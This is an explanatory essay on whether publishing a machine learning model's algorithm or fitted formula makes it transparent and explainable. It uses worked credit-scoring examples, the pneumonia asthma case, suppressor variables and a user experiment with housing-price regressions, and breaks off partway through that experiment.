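# Can Machine Learning Models Be Made Transparent and Explainable by Exposing Their Algorithms and Mathematical Functions?

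## What is exposed when a model's algorithm or function is shown, and what is that meant to achieve?

A machine learning model is a rule that a computer derives from data. It turns an input, such as the details of a loan application, into an output, such as an estimated risk of default. Transparency is how much of the model's workings a person can inspect. Interpretability is how well that person can understand the rule by inspecting it, and explainability is how well someone can give people usable reasons for the model's outputs. A common view is that older and simpler models have all three almost automatically, because anyone can print their formulas, and that only complex models such as neural networks lack them.

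The debate is mostly about supervised learning, in which a computer learns from past cases with known outcomes. In an example from Molnar's *Machine Learning*, the computer learns patterns from past house sales that let it estimate the value of another house.

### Algorithm, code, function and data

"Showing the algorithm" can mean more than one thing, as a small example illustrates. *A Comprehensive Guide to Explainable AI* (Hsieh, Bi and colleagues, 2024) predicts house prices using four sales as training data. A house of 1,500 square feet with three bedrooms sold for $300,000, one of 2,000 with four for $400,000, one of 2,500 with four for $500,000, and one of 3,000 with five for $600,000.

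The learning algorithm is the procedure that fits a model to the data. Here it is least squares, which looks for the three numbers $\beta_0, \beta_1, \beta_2$ that make the total squared error

$$\sum_i \left(\text{price}_i - \beta_0 - \beta_1\,\text{area}_i - \beta_2\,\text{bedrooms}_i\right)^2$$

as small as possible. The source code is a few lines of Python that call a ready-made least-squares routine. The fitted function is what comes out at the end, and for these houses it is simply price = 200 × area, since every price is exactly 200 times the floor area. The numbers 0, 200 and 0 are its parameters, or weights.

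Someone who saw only the learning algorithm, or only the routine that carries it out, would know how sales turn into weights but not what the weights are. The same routine would produce different weights for four other houses. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) makes the same distinction, noting that a person can understand how an algorithm learns and converges on a solution without understanding the learned model or any of its predictions. Showing how a particular model treats a particular house therefore requires exposing the fitted function.

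Fitted functions come in a few basic shapes. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

$$f(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_n x_n$$

Logistic regression passes that sum through a curve to give a probability. A decision tree makes a prediction by following a series of questions. In one example from Hsieh and colleagues, a tree predicts that a customer over 30 will subscribe to a product, and that a younger customer will subscribe only with an income above 40,000 dollars. The learning algorithm for a tree chooses questions that split the data into groups that are as unmixed as possible. One measure of mixture is the Gini impurity, $1 - \sum_i p_i^2$, where $p_i$ is the share of class $i$ in the group. It is zero when everyone in the group belongs to one class.

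An ensemble of trees takes a vote among, or averages, the answers of many trees trained on different portions of the data. A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple non-linear function, and passes the result to the next layer. With one intermediate layer, the network's function is $f(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$, where the $W$s and $b$s are tables of weights and $\sigma$ is the non-linear function.

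### The claim as an argument

Step by step, the common view runs as follows:

1. One can write down the fitted function of a traditional model.
2. Anyone who has the written function can inspect it.
3. Anyone who inspects it understands it.
4. So exposing the function makes the model transparent and explainable.

A rider adds that the argument fails for neural networks and their like.

Few authors say outright that exposing a model's function makes it transparent, but Hsieh and colleagues come close. They write that the coefficients of a house-price regression "can be easily inspected and interpreted, making it transparent". *Machine Learning-Guided Protein Engineering*, a 2023 review, says that algorithms without much mathematical complexity can often be explained as they stand, through the path down a tree or the weights in a simple equation. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*,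 a 2026 survey, is more careful. It says only that people can often directly understand shallow trees and sparse linear models, in which few inputs carry any weight. The words "sparse" and "shallow" make this a claim about a model's size rather than its kind.

Step 1 is true of neural networks as well as regressions. *Opening the black box of machine learning in radiology* (2020) describes a deep learning model as a set of parameters and design choices, such as the network's layout, that define a non-linear function from inputs to target values. Anyone who has the weights can print that function. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) lists two large language models whose developers have published the weights, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and Kimi K2 with a trillion. Steps 1 and 2 hold for both regressions and neural networks, so if exposure achieves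 something different for each, the difference must arise at step 3.

Step 3 can fail even for a function with only two inputs. The fitted function for the four houses has no base price and gives bedrooms no weight. Hsieh and colleagues nonetheless describe it as having a positive base price and a positive price per bedroom, with 150 dollars per square foot and 25,000 dollars per bedroom as sample figures. Without a base price, those figures match the first two sales but miss the other two by 25,000 dollars each, and adding a base price cannot make them fit all four. A reader can catch this textbook error with a pencil, which counts in favour of short formulas, but specialists in explanation still made it.

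### What "understood" could mean

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers often called models interpretable without defining the term, and distinguished three levels at which a model might be transparent.

Simulatability applies to the model as a whole. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. "Reasonable" is subjective, but Lipton points out that human capacity is so limited that the ambiguity spans only a few orders of magnitude. For a decision tree, simulatability can refer to the whole tree or to a single prediction. A tree twenty yes-or-no questions deep can have more than a million endpoints, but each prediction takes at most twenty answers, so a person could follow any one prediction without ever understanding the tree as a whole.

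A model is decomposable if a person can state what each input, parameter and calculation means. For example, a node in a decision tree might stand for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". A model built on anonymous or heavily engineered inputs is not decomposable, even if it is short.

Algorithmic transparency, in Lipton's sense, applies to the learning algorithm. For a linear model, we understand the shape of the error surface and can prove that training reaches a unique solution, provided that no input is an exact combination of the others. Lipton found no such guarantee for deep networks. We can therefore literally claim to know the algorithm for least squares, but this level of transparency is the least directly connected to any particular decision.

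Lipton concluded that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable. A model with enough inputs, or a deep enough tree, could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Lipton also distinguished transparency from post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method accounts for an output after training. People, for example, give reasons for their decisions even though their brains are not transparent at any of the three levels. Transparency and explanation are therefore separate goals in Step 4 of the argument, and a model could achieve either without the other.

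The most elaborate version of the common view builds on these levels. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, surveyed about 400 works and divided models into two camps. Linear and logistic regression, decision trees, k-nearest neighbours (which classify a case by a vote among the most similar past cases), rule-based learners, generalized additive models (which add up one curve per input) and Bayesian models count as transparent. Tree ensembles, support vector machines and the several types of neural network do not. Four rows give the idea:

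| Model | A person can simulate it while | It is only decomposable once | It is only algorithmically transparent once | Post-hoc analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | inputs are readable and interact little | inputs and interactions are too many to take in together | only mathematical tools can analyse them | Not needed |
| Decision tree | the tree is small and its features are clear | its size rules out a full run-through | it grows further and uses complex feature relations | Not needed |
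| Tree ensemble | never | never | never | Needed |
| Multi-layer neural network | never | never | never | Needed |

The last column is hard to reconcile with the middle ones, because a regression that has grown until it can be analyzed only with mathematical tools is still marked "Not needed". Barredo Arrieta and colleagues are more cautious in the accompanying text, where they write that even linear regression may need post-hoc techniques when the audience is not expert. They cite an experiment in which users estimated outcomes correctly in 10% of cases when results were presented as probabilities, and in 46% when they were presented as natural frequencies, such as "three in every hundred".

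Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also changed Lipton's scheme in two ways. First, they use "algorithmic transparency" for the process by which a model gets from input to output, whereas Lipton used it for training. Second, they nest the levels, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable. This nesting seems wrong, because a three-question tree on inputs labelled V1, V2 and V3 is easy to simulate, but without a key to the labels nobody can say what any part of it means.

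Belle and Papantonis (2020), in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, reproduce a shortened version of the table. They write that it is "convention" to regard trees and linear regression as transparent and random forests and deep learning as opaque, partly because hardly anyone now deploys a neural network with a single unit. Such a network would be about as readable as a regression. The classification is based on the typical size of the models used in each family, which is a sensible rule of thumb but a poor basis for saying that a given model needs no explanation.

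### The kinds of opacity that disclosure leaves in place

Part of the argument's appeal comes from the word "transparent". The Alan Turing Institute's *Transparency and Explainability* begins from two dictionary senses: one can see clearly through a transparent object, and a transparent process is open to inspection and free from secrets. Exposing a model's algorithm or function opens it to inspection, but step 3 of the argument requires that one can see through it clearly.

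Sources disagree on whether transparency means disclosure. When Hohensinner and colleagues classify language models, they use "transparent" to mean only that a model's architecture and parameters are published. They call closed models opaque, and they state explicitly that models of this size are not inherently interpretable. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, takes nearly the opposite view in *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, part of its AI principles. It says transparency does not generally extend to releasing source code or datasets, since these may be too complex to help anyone understand an outcome and may also be trade secrets.

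Jenna Burrell, who studies technology and society, distinguished three sources of opacity in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016). The first is secrecy, where a company or state hides its system to protect a competitive advantage or prevent manipulation. The second is technical illiteracy, because most people lack the skill to read code and formulas. The third is a mismatch between high-dimensional mathematics and human reasoning, which proceeds step by step and looks for meaning. Even an expert with complete access faces this mismatch. Burrell's examples included a spam filter as well as a neural network that recognises handwritten digits, so the mismatch is not limited to neural networks.

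Exposure directly removes only the secrecy. It may help with illiteracy indirectly, if people who can read a model take on the work of informing those who cannot. It does nothing by itself about the mismatch. Kimi K2's trillion weights are public, but they are still too many for anyone to grasp. The argument that seeing a formula leads to understanding looks strongest where secrecy was the only obstacle, as with a short scoring formula that a competent reader has not seen.

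### Who asks, and what they need to do

Whether exposure is enough depends on what someone wants to do with the model. Lipton observed that people ask for interpretability when a model's formal objective, usually accuracy on test data, leaves out something they care about. If only accuracy mattered, they could measure it without looking inside the model. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues list the goals researchers pursue. Informativeness, roughly information about the relations inside a model, is a goal in more than a hundred of the works they cite, while fairness is a goal in fourteen and causal knowledge in seven.

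Someone affected by a model's decision, such as a rejected loan applicant, needs to know whether it rested on a mistake and what could change it. Lipton set two conditions for an explanation that supports a challenge: the reasoning must rest on claims that could be false, and there must be a way to contest them and have the decision revised. A printed scoring formula can meet the first condition if it shows the number of late payments the lender counted and the applicant can see that the number is wrong. The second requires a procedure, which no formula supplies. Exposing a formula can also make it easier to manipulate. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, builds its scores with logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason, but borrowers who know the factors can improve their debt ratio by requesting higher credit limits while spending as before, without becoming any more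 able to repay.

Auditors, whether risk analysts inside a bank or regulators outside it, have to test a model against standards that its makers may not have applied. Belle and Papantonis write that analysts challenge the model and check its robustness before it goes into use, while regulators inspect its reliability and its effects on customers. Accuracy figures don't show whether a model that predicts reoffending discriminates by race. Auditors can also examine a secret model without its details being made public. *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a piece of EU training material, explains that under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, market surveillance authorities can obtain the documentation, datasets and, in certain cases, source code of high-risk systems.

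Developers want to find and fix faults. They need to know whether a model has picked up a spurious pattern, and whether more data or another input would help. They are a difficult case for the common view that exposing a model explains it, because they can already see their own models. The developer of a neural network has the learning algorithm, the code, every weight and usually the training data, but may still be unable to say why the network got a case wrong.

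A scientist uses the model to learn about something outside it. Lipton's examples are regressions that reveal a strong association between smoking and lung cancer, or between thalidomide and birth defects. Here the reader wants the formula itself, and a short one is an advantage. But least squares can use any association that reduces error, and an unobserved factor may cause both variables. A scientist can understand every term of such a formula and still have only a hypothesis that needs an experiment to test it.

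## What can be read from the formula of a small model, and where is it misread?

Suppose a lender uses logistic regression to estimate whether applicants will default on a loan, and publishes the whole fitted function:

$$z = -1 + 0.8\,m - 0.5\,k + 0.3\,l$$

Here $m$ is the number of the applicant's missed payments, $k$ is yearly income in units of €10,000, and $l$ is the number of open loans. $z$ is the log-odds of default, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of repayment. The function $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts $z$ to the probability of default, so $z = 0$ means a probability of 50% and lower values of $z$ mean a lower probability.

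An applicant with two missed payments, an income of €30,000 and one open loan gets $z = -1 + 1.6 - 1.5 + 0.3 = -0.6$, which gives a default probability of about 0.35. Anyone with a calculator can check this. If the lender had counted three missed payments by mistake, the probability would have been about 0.55, and the applicant could show where the error was.

The formula also gives the effect of any change in the inputs. With one missed payment fewer, $z$ falls to −1.4 and the probability to about 0.20. The ratio of two weights shows how their inputs compare. Here 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, so one missed payment offsets €16,000 of income. If the lender refuses everyone above 20%, this applicant can work out a counterfactual explanation from the formula, without a separate method. An extra €16,000 of income would be enough, while closing the loan would only lower the probability to 0.29.

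Even these weights can be misread. A missed payment adds 0.8 to everyone's log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 2.2, but its effect on the probability varies. For a very safe applicant with $z = -4$, one fewer missed payment lowers the probability only from 1.8% to 0.8%. The size of a weight also depends on the unit. If income were measured in euros, its weight would be −0.00005, but the model would be the same.

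How much each input contributed depends on how contribution is defined. One method multiplies each weight by the applicant's value for that input. Another compares the applicant with the average. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives the second kind of contribution for input $i$ in a linear model as $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, where $\mu_i$ is the input's average. Suppose the average applicant has half a missed payment, earns €35,000 and has two open loans.

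| Input | Weight × value | Weight × (value − average) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | +1.6 | +1.2 |
| Income | −1.5 | +0.25 |
| Open loans | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Starting point | −1 | −1.75 |

Both columns add up to −0.6. Income counts in the applicant's favour in the left column but against them in the right, because they earn less than average. A lender that had to name a second reason for refusal would name open loans using the left column and low income using the right. Both calculations are correct, but the right column uses averages from the data, so someone who has only the formula can't compute it.

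### Why people can read such formulas

Philosophers have mostly written about models nobody can read. In *ML interpretability*, Räz (2024) asks instead what makes a linear model or a small decision tree easy to understand. Räz studies the fitted function as a whole rather than single predictions. A person understands the function to the extent that they grasp it, for instance by seeing how the output changes when an input changes, or by recognising the function's shape in a picture.

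A linear model is additive, so no input alters the effect of another. Its effects are also constant, so the same change in an input always produces the same change in the output. These two properties allow what Räz calls local-to-global inference, in which someone who knows how the function behaves at one point knows how it behaves at every point. Räz restricted the analysis to models with a continuous output, and it applies to the credit formula only up to the calculation of $z$. The probability is a nonlinear function of $z$, which is why the safe applicant gained so little from having one fewer missed payment.

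Decision trees have none of these properties. A tree divides the possible inputs into regions $R_i$ and gives one answer $c_i$ in each:

$$f(x) = \sum_i c_i \cdot I(x \in R_i)$$

The indicator $I$ is 1 if the case falls in the region and 0 otherwise. A lender's tree might give a default probability of 0.10 to anyone with at most one missed payment, 0.40 to anyone with more who earns under €40,000, and 0.15 to everyone else. The applicant with two missed payments and an income of €30,000 therefore gets 0.40. Raising that income to €35,000 leaves the probability unchanged, while raising it to €40,000 lowers the probability to 0.15. A reader can't infer the tree's behavior elsewhere from its behavior at one point, so they have to start with the whole partition and then read the value for each region.

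Such a partition is easy to read because of how the learning algorithm builds it. The algorithm splits one variable at one threshold, splits the resulting pieces again, and assigns each final region the average outcome of its training cases. A short list of conditions therefore describes each region, whereas an arbitrary division into boxes could take pages to describe. A tree that grows without limit can fit any finite dataset perfectly, but its partition is then as complicated as the data. For this reason, Räz calls only small trees interpretable.

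Generalized additive models, or GAMs, keep the additivity of linear models and give up constant effects:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$$

The left-hand side is the expected outcome transformed by $g$, usually into log-odds when the outcome is yes or no. Each $f_j$ can be any curve, and *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) treats linear models and simple scoring systems as special cases in which the curves are straight lines. A reader can plot each curve on its own, because the effect of changing one input does not depend on the values of the others. For example, if income matters a great deal up to €30,000 and hardly at all above it, the plot will bend at that point.

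Räz also looked at multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS), a method that combines the two approaches. It adds up simple functions that are flat on one side of a threshold and sloped on the other, and can multiply them so that inputs interact. Regrouping the terms shows which inputs act alone and which act in pairs. The procedure penalises both extra variables and extra splits when selecting the final model, and Räz points out that no theory determines how to weigh one against the other.

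Räz draws four dimensions of interpretability from these cases. A function becomes harder to understand with more inputs, a larger model, more complicated curves for single inputs, and more complex interactions between inputs. Neural networks usually do badly on all four. The dimensions don't combine into a single score. A small tree can be easy to follow even when several inputs interact, and a GAM may be hard to understand despite having no interactions, because its curves can be too wiggly for anyone to describe. Räz agrees with Lipton that interpretability takes several forms, but rejects Lipton's suggestion that this might make it ill-defined. Räz compares it to mathematics, where different theorems need different methods of proof, but anyone competent can check whether a given proof works.

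That seems right but incomplete. For each of these families, one can state what a reader is able to do with the formula and how. Experiments are needed to show whether actual readers manage it, and how quickly the ability fades as a model grows is a separate question.

### The asthma rule

The best-known practical argument for reading a fitted function comes from medicine. In the mid-1990s, a large research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor.) But another method produced written rules, and one of them was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

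Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the rule linking asthma to a lower risk of death from pneumonia reflected a real pattern. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatics the intensive care that lowered their risk.

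The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without asthmatics, but they worried about patterns they had not found. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, which could have led the network to treat pregnancy as protective. They withheld the networks and chose logistic regression instead. It had the asthma fault too, but they could see it as a negative weight and set that weight to zero or make it positive.

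Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the pneumonia datasets, with 14,199 patients, 46 inputs and 1,542 deaths. They fitted a GAM with ten added terms for pairs of inputs, which the algorithm selected from 1,035 possible pairs, giving 56 graphs in all. This readable model had an AUC of 0.857, slightly higher than logistic regression (0.843) and a random forest, which is an ensemble of trees (0.846). In the graphs, asthma was again associated with lower risk, as were chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps because such patients also get care earlier.

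The rule-based system of the 1990s did not expose every problem. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, from a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, reports that the system had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease. The researchers recognised the problems with these two conditions only when they saw the GAM's graphs, though they believe the original neural network had them as well.

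The additive form also makes the model easy to repair. Caruana and colleagues shift each graph so that it averages zero over the training patients. Anyone can then redraw a graph by hand, or delete it without pushing the predictions up or down overall. Deleting asthma from the data and retraining would be riskier, since related inputs such as wheezing could take over part of its effect.

This is strong evidence that exposing a function can help find faults, but the formula showed the researchers only a minus sign. They needed medical knowledge to recognise the sign as suspicious, and knowledge of how hospitals treat asthmatics to explain it. They also could not get a correct replacement from the formula, because the data contained few asthmatics who had gone without intensive care. A fault that no expert finds surprising would remain in the model, even though the graphs show it. Whether something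 is a fault also depends on how the model is used. In the slides for the talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) called the unrepaired model good for health insurers, who want to predict deaths under the care patients actually receive.

### Weights that change with the other inputs

A weight describes an input's role alongside the other inputs in the formula, but readers naturally take it as a fact about the input itself, such as that missed payments are bad or income is good. Caruana and colleagues warn that if they added or removed inputs and retrained, some of the remaining graphs would change. Lipton gives the example of flu vaccination, whose association with flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity.

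*Misleading Epidemiological and Statistical Evidence in the Presence of Simpson's Paradox* gives a similar example using simulated data on 320 people with the chronic lung disease COPD. Overall, people vaccinated against flu had more acute respiratory infections than unvaccinated people. But among patients with mild disease, those vaccinated had half the risk of those unvaccinated, and among patients with severe disease, they had 0.83 times the risk. This happens because severity affects both who gets vaccinated and who falls ill. A regression on vaccination alone would give vaccination a positive weight, but adding severity as an input would make that weight negative.

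Real studies have this problem too. *Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias* (Remschmidt, Wichmann and Harder, 2015) reviewed 23 observational studies of flu vaccines and judged 19 to be at high risk of bias. Fourteen were at risk because people with a medical reason to be vaccinated differ in health from everyone else, two because healthier people are more likely to get vaccinated, and three for both reasons. The distortion can therefore go in either direction, and a model's weight on vaccination doesn't show which.

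The same can happen with the credit formula. Suppose the lender drops income and refits the formula to the old scores by least squares, and that among applicants with the same number of missed payments, each additional open loan goes with €10,000 more income, because banks lend more readily to people who earn more. The weight on open loans then changes from 0.3 to 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so an extra loan now lowers the estimated risk instead of raising it. Neither formula is wrong, because the old weight describes what an extra loan indicates about an applicant whose income the lender knows, and the new weight describes what it indicates when the lender doesn't know the income.

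A weight is usually read as the effect of one input while the others stay fixed, but this can describe a change that never happens. Caruana and colleagues built a second model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. For one high-risk patient, the four largest terms were the number of inpatient visits ever, in the last year, in the last six months and in the last three months, which added 0.31, 0.30, 0.28 and 0.21 to the log-odds. One more admission would raise all four counts at once, so the effect of raising only one can be calculated correctly but applies to no possible patient.

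The curves of a GAM can also be ambiguous. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) describes several ways in which a GAM can be non-identifiable, meaning that the data do not determine a single set of curves. In the simplest case, raising the age curve by one point everywhere and lowering another curve by one point leaves the predictions unchanged. This is harmless, and centring the graphs, as Caruana and colleagues do, removes the ambiguity. A harder case arises when two inputs always rise and fall together in the data. The predictions then stay the same however the model divides the effect between the two curves, so if one curve is steep and the other flat, the difference may come only from the fitting procedure. Zhang and colleagues urge restraint in calling such models interpretable or suitable for safety-critical use.

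### Inputs that only cancel noise

A more surprising misreading concerns inputs that have no relation to the outcome at all. Take two independent quantities, a signal $s$ and some noise $n$. The model sees $x_1 = s + n$ and $x_2 = n$, and has to predict $y = s$. The perfect formula is

$$y = x_1 - x_2$$

The two inputs get weights of equal size, even though $x_2$ is pure noise and on its own predicts $y$ no better than guessing. $x_2$ gets its weight because the model uses it to remove the noise from $x_1$. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable.

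Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, give a medical version, in which a disease is equally common in both sexes but the normal level of its blood marker differs between them. With made-up numbers, suppose the normal reading is 10 in women and 15 in men, and the disease adds 3. A healthy man then has a higher reading than a sick woman. The formula

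$$\text{reading} - 10 - 5 \cdot \text{male}$$

gives 3 for every sick person and 0 for every healthy one. A clinician who looks at the −5 may well conclude that men are less prone to the disease, which is false.

This case is awkward for auditors because the −5 removes any connection between the formula's output and sex. If someone deleted that term to make the formula fairer and diagnosed by the reading alone, any cut-off between 13 and 15 would flag every man and no woman. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) makes the corresponding point about hiring. The same non-zero weight on a protected attribute may mean that the model uses the attribute to predict performance, or that it is removing the attribute's influence from other inputs.

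A model's predictions can vary with an input that has zero weight in its formula. Chen and colleagues fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to American health survey data and left out body mass index. The predictions still varied with body mass index because it correlates with inputs the model used, such as waist circumference. In the same way, the results of a lender's formula that omits ethnicity can vary with ethnicity through other inputs.

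Suppressors can even get the largest weight. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) constructed an example with two measurement channels and two classes that differ only in the first channel. The first channel alone had a correlation of 0.83 with the class, and the second had 0.04. The best linear classifier combined them to reach 0.92, and gave the second channel twice the weight of the first. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who used the weights of a brain-signal classifier to decide where it is safe to cut could remove the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue. Wilming and colleagues note that making the model sparse doesn't reliably help, because the best short formula may still need the suppressor. GAMs have the same weakness as linear models, according to Clark, Wilming and colleagues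 (2025) in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*.

For linear models there is a simple correction. Instead of reading the weight of an input, one computes how the input varies together with the model's output:

$$a_j = \operatorname{Cov}(x_j, f(x))$$

In the two-input example, the output is $s$. The covariance of $x_1 = s + n$ with $s$ is the variance of $s$, and the covariance of $x_2 = n$ with $s$ is zero, so the suppressor drops out. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives the same zero covariance for a classifier whose two inputs have correlated noise. Some brain researchers now convert a model's weights to covariances in this way before interpreting them. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, which predicts behaviour from brain connections,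 does this for every round of training, on the grounds that raw weights cannot be interpreted directly.

The correction requires the covariances of the inputs, which have to be computed from the data, so someone who has only the published formula can't make it. The correction also has a different use from the weight. In the blood test, the covariance between sex and the output is zero, which is what someone studying the disease needs to know. But the result is still off by 5 if a clerk enters the wrong sex, so someone checking the clerk's work needs the weight.

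Such examples show that a weight should not be read as the input's own relation to the outcome. Wilming and colleagues go further and conclude that the examples refute the idea that linear models are easy to interpret. That conclusion is too strong, because the −5 correctly reflects that, among people with the same reading, a man is less likely to be ill than a woman, since his normal level is higher. The examples are also idealised, as few real inputs are exactly independent of the outcome. An input that is partly informative and partly cancels noise is probably more common, and its weight mixes the two roles in proportions that the formula doesn't show.

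### Readable formulas over unreadable inputs

So far every input has had a plain meaning. The credit formula can lose its readability without any change in what it computes. Define $u = m + l$ and $v = m - l$, the sum and the difference of missed payments and open loans. Then

$$z = -1 + 0.55\,u - 0.5\,k + 0.25\,v$$

gives every applicant exactly the same score as before. It has as many terms and is just as linear. But a reader who sees only "u" and "v" can't tell what happens after a missed payment, and one who knows the definitions has to do algebra first, because a missed payment raises both. Real preprocessing is often much harder to undo than this. For such a model, exposing the fitted function means little unless the lender also exposes the steps that produce its inputs.

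Lipton regards this as a usual consequence of making linear models competitive. Deep networks tend to work on raw or lightly processed data, while a linear model often needs heavily engineered inputs to come close to them in accuracy. Its formula then stays simple because the complexity has moved into the inputs. In an earlier study of clinical records, Lipton and others found that linear models could approach the performance of a recurrent neural network, a type designed for sequences, only by giving up decomposability.

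Raw inputs don't guarantee a readable formula either. A logistic regression on greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels has 785 parameters and the same additive form as the credit formula. Each term multiplies the brightness of one pixel by a weight. The arithmetic is clear, but the same pixel may fall on the object in one picture and on the background in the next, so the term doesn't correspond to anything a person would give as a reason. Haufe and colleagues suggest in their 2024 paper that lighting, weather or an object standing in the way could also act as suppressors in images.

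Even an input with an ordinary name may not measure what the name suggests. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a heart rate of zero. The hospitals had entered zero for patients whose rate they had not measured or had assumed to be normal, and the dataset contained no recorded value between 40 and 120. The graph labelled "heart rate" therefore mostly showed whether a patient's rate had been recorded. Caruana and colleagues discovered this because the plotted curve had an odd shape. A single weight in a linear formula would probably have hidden the problem.

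### Understanding the model and understanding the world

Räz answers several of these objections by distinguishing understanding *of* a model, which means knowing what the fitted function does, from understanding *with* a model, which means using it to learn about whatever the data describe. Räz grants that Lipton's complaints about linear weights depending on the choice of inputs and on preprocessing are valid in substance, but argues that they concern understanding *with* a model. For example, a reader of the vaccination model can know exactly how it handles every patient's data and still draw the wrong conclusions about vaccines.

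Räz was answering Lipton, but the reply also applies to suppressors. Nothing is hidden in $y = x_1 - x_2$, and the reader goes wrong only by inferring that $x_2$ is related to $y$ in the world. Likewise, the asthma rule correctly shows that the model assigns asthmatics a lower risk, but it would be a mistake to infer that asthma protects them.

Two experiments by Chen and colleagues show that the distinction matters in practice. They trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, an American peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's inputs by importance in two ways. One ranking used the share $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$ from the table above. The other spread credit across correlated inputs, whether or not the model relied on them. They then set up to ten inputs to their average, one after another in each ranking's order, and recorded how far the predicted risk of default fell.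 It fell much further with the first ranking, which is nearly true by definition, since that ranking picks the inputs that change the formula's output most.

The other experiment reversed the result. Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The ranking that spread credit across correlated genes recovered more of the 40 true causes. An applicant who wants a different decision needs an account that is true to the model, while a biologist choosing genes for the next experiment needs one that is true to the data. The formula directly provides the account the applicant needs, but the biologist must combine it with knowledge of how the inputs vary together.

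Räz's reply works less well for engineered inputs. If the fitted function begins at $u$ and $v$, a reader who can calculate with them understands it. But an applicant's record contains missed payments and loans, and someone who can't say what the lender's system does with those doesn't understand the model in any sense that would help them. Whether a reader understands the function therefore depends on where we take it to begin, and for a person affected by a decision, it should begin with the facts on their record.

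People may rarely want only the first kind of understanding. Haufe and colleagues argued in 2024 that the usual purposes of explanations, including finding faults in data, making discoveries and choosing interventions, all require information about how the data arose. They accept that a sparse formula leaves fewer inputs to investigate. Some real uses, such as checking a sum or predicting the lender's next answer, don't require that information, but people easily move from these to questions that do. An applicant who pays off the open loan with savings is certain to lower $z$ by 0.3 under the formula. But the formula doesn't show whether this makes default any less likely, since the same applicant now has less money for a bad month.

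## Do people understand and use a model better when its workings are shown?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest direct test of this question, four experiments with 3,800 people recruited on a website where people do small tasks for pay. The team preregistered the experiments by recording their hypotheses before collecting any data. Participants estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with the help of a linear regression.

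Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area, number of bedrooms and distance from the subway. Only the presentation of the model varied. Some people had a model with two inputs and some a model with all eight. In each case, half of them saw the coefficients, and the other half saw a closed box that produced a price. The two-input formula was

$$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000$$

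The eight-input formula kept these three numbers and added six more weights. The two models' predictions, rounded to the nearest $100,000, were the same for every apartment but one, so any difference in how the groups behaved came from what they could see of the model.

### What people did with the coefficients

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Each practised on ten apartments with known prices. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and estimated the price themselves. A fifth group worked without a model.

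People who saw the two-input formula were the best at predicting the model's output, as the team had expected. People who saw the eight-input formula were the worst, behind even those who saw no coefficients. So even for a linear regression, showing the function made its output easier to predict only when the function was very short.

The team also expected people to stay closer to the predictions of the short, visible model than to those of the long, hidden one, but found no significant difference. On ordinary apartments, people would have been more accurate if they had followed the model instead of adjusting its predictions. Participants did report more confidence in the short, visible model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference did not appear in the second experiment.

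The most surprising result concerned an apartment that the researchers had invented. It had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-input formula gives

$$3 \times 350{,}000 + 726 \times 1{,}000 - 260{,}000 = 1{,}516{,}000$$

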